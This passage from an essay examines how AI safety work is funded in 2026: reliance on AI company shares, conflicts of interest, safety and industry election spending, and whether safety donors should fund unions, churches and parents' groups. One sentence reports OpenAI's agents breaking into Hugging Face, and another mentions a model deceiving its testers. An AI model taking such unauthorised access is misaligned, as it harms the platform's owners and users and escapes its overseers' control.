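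A fall in AI shares would also hit several funders at once, which the concentration score doesn't capture. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic (then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research) also invested. Funders linked to those four investors provided about 85 per cent of the 2025 money in the bulletin's table. The investors had other wealth, and some may have sold or given away their stakes, so Anthropic shares may have funded less than that. But the funders are still less independent of each other than the table's separate rows suggest, and the OpenAI Foundation's money is tied to AI even more directly.

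Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood, which relies on grants from Coefficient and which OpenAI called in after OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. "Derivative" describes the money expected from AI IPOs better than it describes Redwood's existing grants, because Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, made his fortune at Facebook.

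Safety funding that depends on AI share prices would arguably rise and fall with the need for it, because the shares will be worth most when AI is advancing fastest and safety work is most urgent. That holds if shares fall because the technology disappoints, but if they fall after a serious accident, money for independent investigators would run out just as governments needed them.

### Can these funders be independent?

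A funder that owns AI shares has a financial reason to prefer mild regulation, whatever its staff believe. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures will by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits from companies that their policy grants might affect. This substantially addresses the financial conflict, but it can't remove personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic and is married to its president.

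Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders could check this by comparing how Coefficient treats grantees that attack Anthropic with how it treats those that attack OpenAI, but nobody seems to have done so.

Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. This rules out donations from many of the richest people who care about AI safety.

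Anthropic's giving will be the least independent. In October the company committed 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund it will wholly own. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. Because the fund is an LLC, it could legally pay for lobbying, but Anthropic promises in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that none of the fund's Anthropic shares will be used for lobbying or political giving. The promise doesn't cover the company's other money, some of which went into the 2026 elections.

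### The election donors

Private foundations can't pay for election campaigns, so AI safety advocates had to find other donors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October. Some of the money came from researchers, including employees of OpenAI and Redwood. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he gave because he didn't want industry money to frighten politicians into silence.

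Tech workers back Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). According to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), two teachers' unions also support it. Unlike most donors in this field, the unions have large memberships. Public First Action depends much more on one source, Anthropic, which gave it $40 million. These donors make the safety side less reliant on Coefficient, but many of them earn their money from AI.

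Leading the Future, the industry's main committee, reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put its spending at $28.4 million, with just over $20 million left. Together, these sums are far below the more than $140 million it had reportedly raised, so either donors had not yet paid all they promised or much of the money went to things other than campaigns. The committee spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

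In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. All five candidates that Guardrails Alliance opposed lost, as did all six targets of Tomorrow Together, another new committee. By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs on the safety side and their populist allies had spent $44.4 million, while the industry's super PACs had spent $27.9 million.

These results are weaker evidence of the money's power than they look. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and nearly all of the defeated targets were Republicans. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the one exception, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails opposed. Public First's record also suggests that party mattered more than its support, because the Democrats it backed won while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot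 measures but, as in Monterey Park, they weren't necessarily endorsing AI safety groups.

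## Should AI safety funders pay for allied groups?

Many people want AI regulated for reasons that have little to do with human extinction. Actors don't want studios to copy their faces, teachers see students using chatbots to do their homework, and some parents blame a chatbot for a child's suicide. AI safety groups already sign letters alongside these people's organisations, which costs almost nothing. Paying those organisations is more contentious. A donor who gives to reduce the risk of catastrophe must decide whether to give some of that money to unions, churches, parents' groups, artists, consumer advocates or conservative family organisations, which would want AI regulated anyway.

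### The alliances of 2026

In March 2026 a group of organisations that rarely agree published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that both campaigns and makes grants, did much of the organising. Its chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate the project, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, describes several workshops to write the text and a meeting in New Orleans to ratify it. The institute presumably paid for most of this. The largest donation to the institute came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

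The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed as individuals. The list's length overstates its breadth, since it includes a travel website and a sports photography business, repeats several names, and has at least 15 of the institute's own people among the individuals. The two unions matter more than most of the rest combined because they have large memberships, elected leaders and income from dues.

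The 33 principles offer something to nearly everyone. Safety groups got a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. Parents got limits on chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment, and religious conservatives got a ban on legal personhood for AI. Unions got little. The text calls for shared prosperity and democratic support for decisions about work, but it doesn't mention layoffs or collective bargaining.

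The Pro-Human AI Coalition is more formal, with a chief executive and more than 50 member organisations. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it in September. Project Liberty, founded by the businessman Frank McCourt, sits on the steering committee with the Future of Life Institute, the Omidyar Network, the Canadian research institute Mila and a group called Ergo Impact. Omidyar and the Future of Life Institute both make grants, so they probably fund the coalition. It plans to coordinate policy, test messages and help design safer AI systems, which is more a programme of work than a demand. Its chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, was president of the Project Liberty Institute, which had signed the Declaration with a note that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

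The Alliance for a Better Future is conservative and has narrower aims. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported in March that the alliance would spend at least $10 million this year campaigning for laws to protect children from AI. The alliance also opposes the industry's efforts to remove state protections. Nine organisations, including the Institute for Family Studies, have people on its policy council. The article names no donors.

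Through the funder collaborative Humanity AI, MacArthur, Omidyar and other foundations have committed $500 million, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors is to manage a pooled fund as fiscal sponsor, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its members believe people should steer the technology, but it isn't an AI safety fund in the usual sense. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is a prominent critic of effective altruism. Groups like these can therefore apply for grants from funders outside AI safety.

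The Future of Life Institute has funded outside groups most directly. Its grants under *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* supported a project to mobilise German and Greek trade unions, a project called "Building Parent Power for AI Safety", and work with labour unions through an online platform for collecting people's views. The institute expected to make grants of $100,000 to $500,000 each, for a total of up to $5 million. That maximum total is less than 1 per cent of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, and less than the $8 million the institute may spend on its own advertising campaign, Protect What's Human.

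### Members, and who needs the money

A safety researcher can explain to a senator how a model might deceive its testers, but a large union has members who vote in that senator's state. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, has about 1.8 million members. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, thinks the cause lacks public pressure. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), he notes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Unions and churches are good at making an issue matter to people, because they see their members regularly and have earned some trust.

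Allied groups will mostly use people's trust in them for their own concerns. Suppose a union spends a fifth of a $500,000 grant advocating for safety tests for advanced models and the rest on job protections. A funder that cares only about the tests has bought $100,000 of work, so the union is the better choice only if it is more than five times as persuasive per dollar spent on the tests as a specialist safety group. That is plausible in a district with thousands of union members and hardly any AI researchers, but much less so at a technical hearing on how to run the tests.

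The allies with the most members tend to need the money least. SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of actors, and it didn't need money from AI safety funders to do so. Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that tech workers and unions launched the political committee of that name with $5 million. If a foundation pays for a campaign that a union would otherwise have funded from its dues, the foundation is in effect funding whatever else the union spends those dues on.

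Small groups are a better case for funding. Bereaved parents can be more persuasive than lobbyists, but they may not be able to afford a flight to the state capital. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) argues that grassroots groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and may be the field's most underfunded area. Gates adds that groups short of money become cautious and pass up chances to achieve something, and that new money would be useful within weeks.

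The evidence for this gap is thin. The groups wrote most of the descriptions of their own work, nobody independently verified them, and Gates founded one of the groups, Humans in Control. A count of good proposals that funders had turned down for lack of money would be more convincing. The survey also covers groups that organise around AI safety itself, and if they are badly short of money, that is a reason to fund them before a teachers' union.

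### Would the allies settle for less?

The Declaration is evidence that a broad alliance need not water down its demands, as is often feared. Teachers, actors and Christian conservatives all signed a text that would prohibit superintelligence for now. The public seems to support this demand too. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, only slightly fewer than the 73 per cent who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. However, the institute chose the questions and asked people to pick between opposing statements, which can make support look firmer than it is.

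Dilution is more likely when legislators choose which of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* to enact. Labels on AI-generated content and limits on children's chatbots are popular and easy to adopt. A legislature could pass both, tell voters it had dealt with AI, and never address superintelligence. Even the testing principle is mainly about chatbots that worsen users' mental health. A separate principle requires outside review of highly autonomous systems before anyone builds them.

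A bargain over state laws would be a harder test of the alliance. The White House has proposed a national AI framework with some protections for children, but The Daily Signal reports that many child safety advocates thought they didn't go far enough. If Congress offered much stronger protections in exchange for overriding state rules on the most advanced models, the Alliance for a Better Future could accept and honestly call it a victory. Safety groups could betray their allies in the same way, by accepting federal testing of advanced models in a bill that overrode state laws on children's chatbots. Grants wouldn't remove either temptation, but a written agreement might, if it specified what each side would refuse.

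Allies also change the message. Ekō, a campaign group that targets big companies, is collecting signatures for the same Declaration. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) attacks billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman for making "the rich even more filthy rich". That language is awkward for a movement whose main funder distributes a billionaire's fortune, but it may still do more good than harm. Haydu's study of the pure food movement found that a wider coalition was possible because members could join for different reasons, and Ekō's supporters don't have to agree with Glenn Beck's reasons for signing.

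AI researcher Katja Grace would rather keep the message fixed and recruit individuals. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes a membership group called Firebell, which people would join by endorsing one statement that AI poses a dire threat and that this is an emergency. Requiring this statement should limit drift in the group's message, but it would probably also keep out people whose main concern is their job. The plan was still a draft in late November.

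### Party labels and donors' reputations

A broad alliance offers some protection against the charge that AI safety is partisan. A Republican who distrusts anything linked to Coefficient Giving may listen to the Institute for Family Studies. In March, the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This gave the Future of Life Institute a relationship with a conservative state government, though the work concerns children's safety rather than catastrophic risk.

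Some funders fear that supporting groups on one side will alienate the other. Coefficient Giving states a preference for nonpartisan work, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has a rule against inflaming debate. Neither policy mentions unions or churches, but a cautious programme officer could cite either as a reason to turn down a group that holds rallies.

garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks this fear is misplaced when a cause is popular. On this view, partisan attacks hurt the politician on the unpopular side, as when President Trump retreated on tariffs, and safety funders should pay for groups on the right as well as the left. The tariff example is encouraging but easier, because markets fell and companies complained at once. The harm that most worries AI safety funders hasn't happened yet.

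The same post argues that groups seldom turn down a donor for also supporting the other side, unless the donor is a famous partisan such as George Soros or Charles Koch. Effective altruism may be turning into another exception. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) covers the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom". Rivals could easily attack a conservative family group for taking the movement's money.

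Critics of the AI industry have a different objection. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that humanists should lead the opposition because effective altruists have too many ties to AI companies and are too willing to let AI run the future. Many churches would find the charge about AI running the future more serious than any party label. The Declaration's preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. A religious group could reasonably ask a donor for its position on that before accepting money.

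### If the main funder leaves

A union's dues don't depend on Coefficient Giving or on the price of AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that the AI model Claude had put it at 10 per cent, and said their own guess would have been higher. Another thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be much less valuable after one. That is probably right if AI stalls, but someone would still have to defend the laws already passed.

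A union would survive the crash but might stop working on AI safety. Some members left the Beldon Fund's state coalitions once grants no longer rewarded cooperation. Beldon also gained a more lasting ally from a small grant to one nursing professor than from a large investment in a national nurses' organisation. A funder who wants a lasting ally should therefore look for members who already care about AI safety, and the largest organisation may not have them.

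### Ways to pay without taking over

Unrestricted grants are the simplest protection. The ally keeps its own priorities, and the funder accepts that much of the money will go to them. This works best when the ally already supports the shared demand. The Future of Life Institute's grant programme aimed instead to "educate and engage" groups in the movement for safe AI. Explaining AI to trade unionists is fine, but a programme with that aim could become movement capture if later grants depended on what the unionists concluded.

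Capping the funder's share of an ally's income protects the ally's independence and, if the grant is also public, makes an accusation of astroturfing harder to sustain. But a cap is hard on small groups. Under a 20 per cent cap, a charity that raises $1 million elsewhere can accept $250,000, while a parents' group that raises $100,000 can accept only $25,000. A cap that starts high for new groups and falls over several years would suit small groups better. Small donors can also help. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, especially wants individual gifts of any size because they would show a broader base of support.

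Funders could also pay into a pool whose trustees come from unions, churches and civil rights groups. Allied groups would then not have to ask Coefficient for money or guess what its staff wanted to hear. But independent trustees might spend most of the pool on copyright or surveillance, and a donor worried about catastrophe would have to accept that. If the donor can replace the trustees whenever it dislikes a grant, the pool offers allies little protection.

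The most cautious option is to pay only for things every ally can use, such as legal drafting, polls and explanations of how AI systems fail, so that no member group depends on the funder for its payroll. But this doesn't cover expenses such as airfare for a parents' group, and shared research is most useful to groups that already have staff to use it.

### One union, three grants

Suppose a state bill would make employers bargain with workers before replacing them with AI, and would make companies let outside experts test their most advanced models before release. A union of 40,000 office workers badly wants the bargaining rule and mildly favours the tests. An AI safety foundation cares mainly about the tests and has $600,000 to offer.

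The union isn't a public charity, so neither safe harbour for foundation grants would cover a payment to it. The foundation would do better to fund the union's education charity, which spends $1 million a year, all of it provided by the union.

| | One-year project grant | Three-year general support | Shared research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Public education about model testing | Anything the charity does | A university study of office jobs and model testing |
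| Paid to the union's charity | $600,000 | $200,000 a year | Nothing |
| Share of the charity's budget | 38 per cent | 17 per cent | None |
| What the charity loses if the union drops testing | Probably any renewal | Nothing for three years | Nothing |

Now the committee chair offers to pass the bargaining rule if the union stops supporting the tests. With the project grant, accepting would probably mean laying off the people the charity has just hired. The $600,000 would give the union's leaders a reason to refuse something their members want, and any member who found out would be right to be angry. The grant could strengthen the union's bargaining position if the chair needs its support and believes it can't back down, since he might then offer both the rule and the tests. If he doesn't need the union, its members may get neither.

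With general support, the union gets the money whatever it decides. It can take the deal or use the offer to demand more help from the safety groups, which strengthens its bargaining position with both the groups and whoever made the offer. The foundation risks paying for three years of work and losing the tests. It can reduce that risk by choosing a union that called for testing before anyone offered it money.

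The research grant leaves the union as independent as before. Its negotiators would have better evidence about which jobs are at risk, but the union would have no extra organisers. If it only mildly favours testing, it would probably take the chair's deal.

General support is the best of the three options if the union already wants the tests, and research is safer if it doesn't. The project grant produces the most visible work on testing but the least reliable ally. Whichever it chooses, the foundation should ask its own grantees to support the bargaining rule. The Future of Life Institute has done something similar without paying anyone. In spring 2026, 40 organisations led by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and three other groups sent Congress a letter on protecting workers from AI. The Future of Life Institute added its name afterwards, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than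 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).
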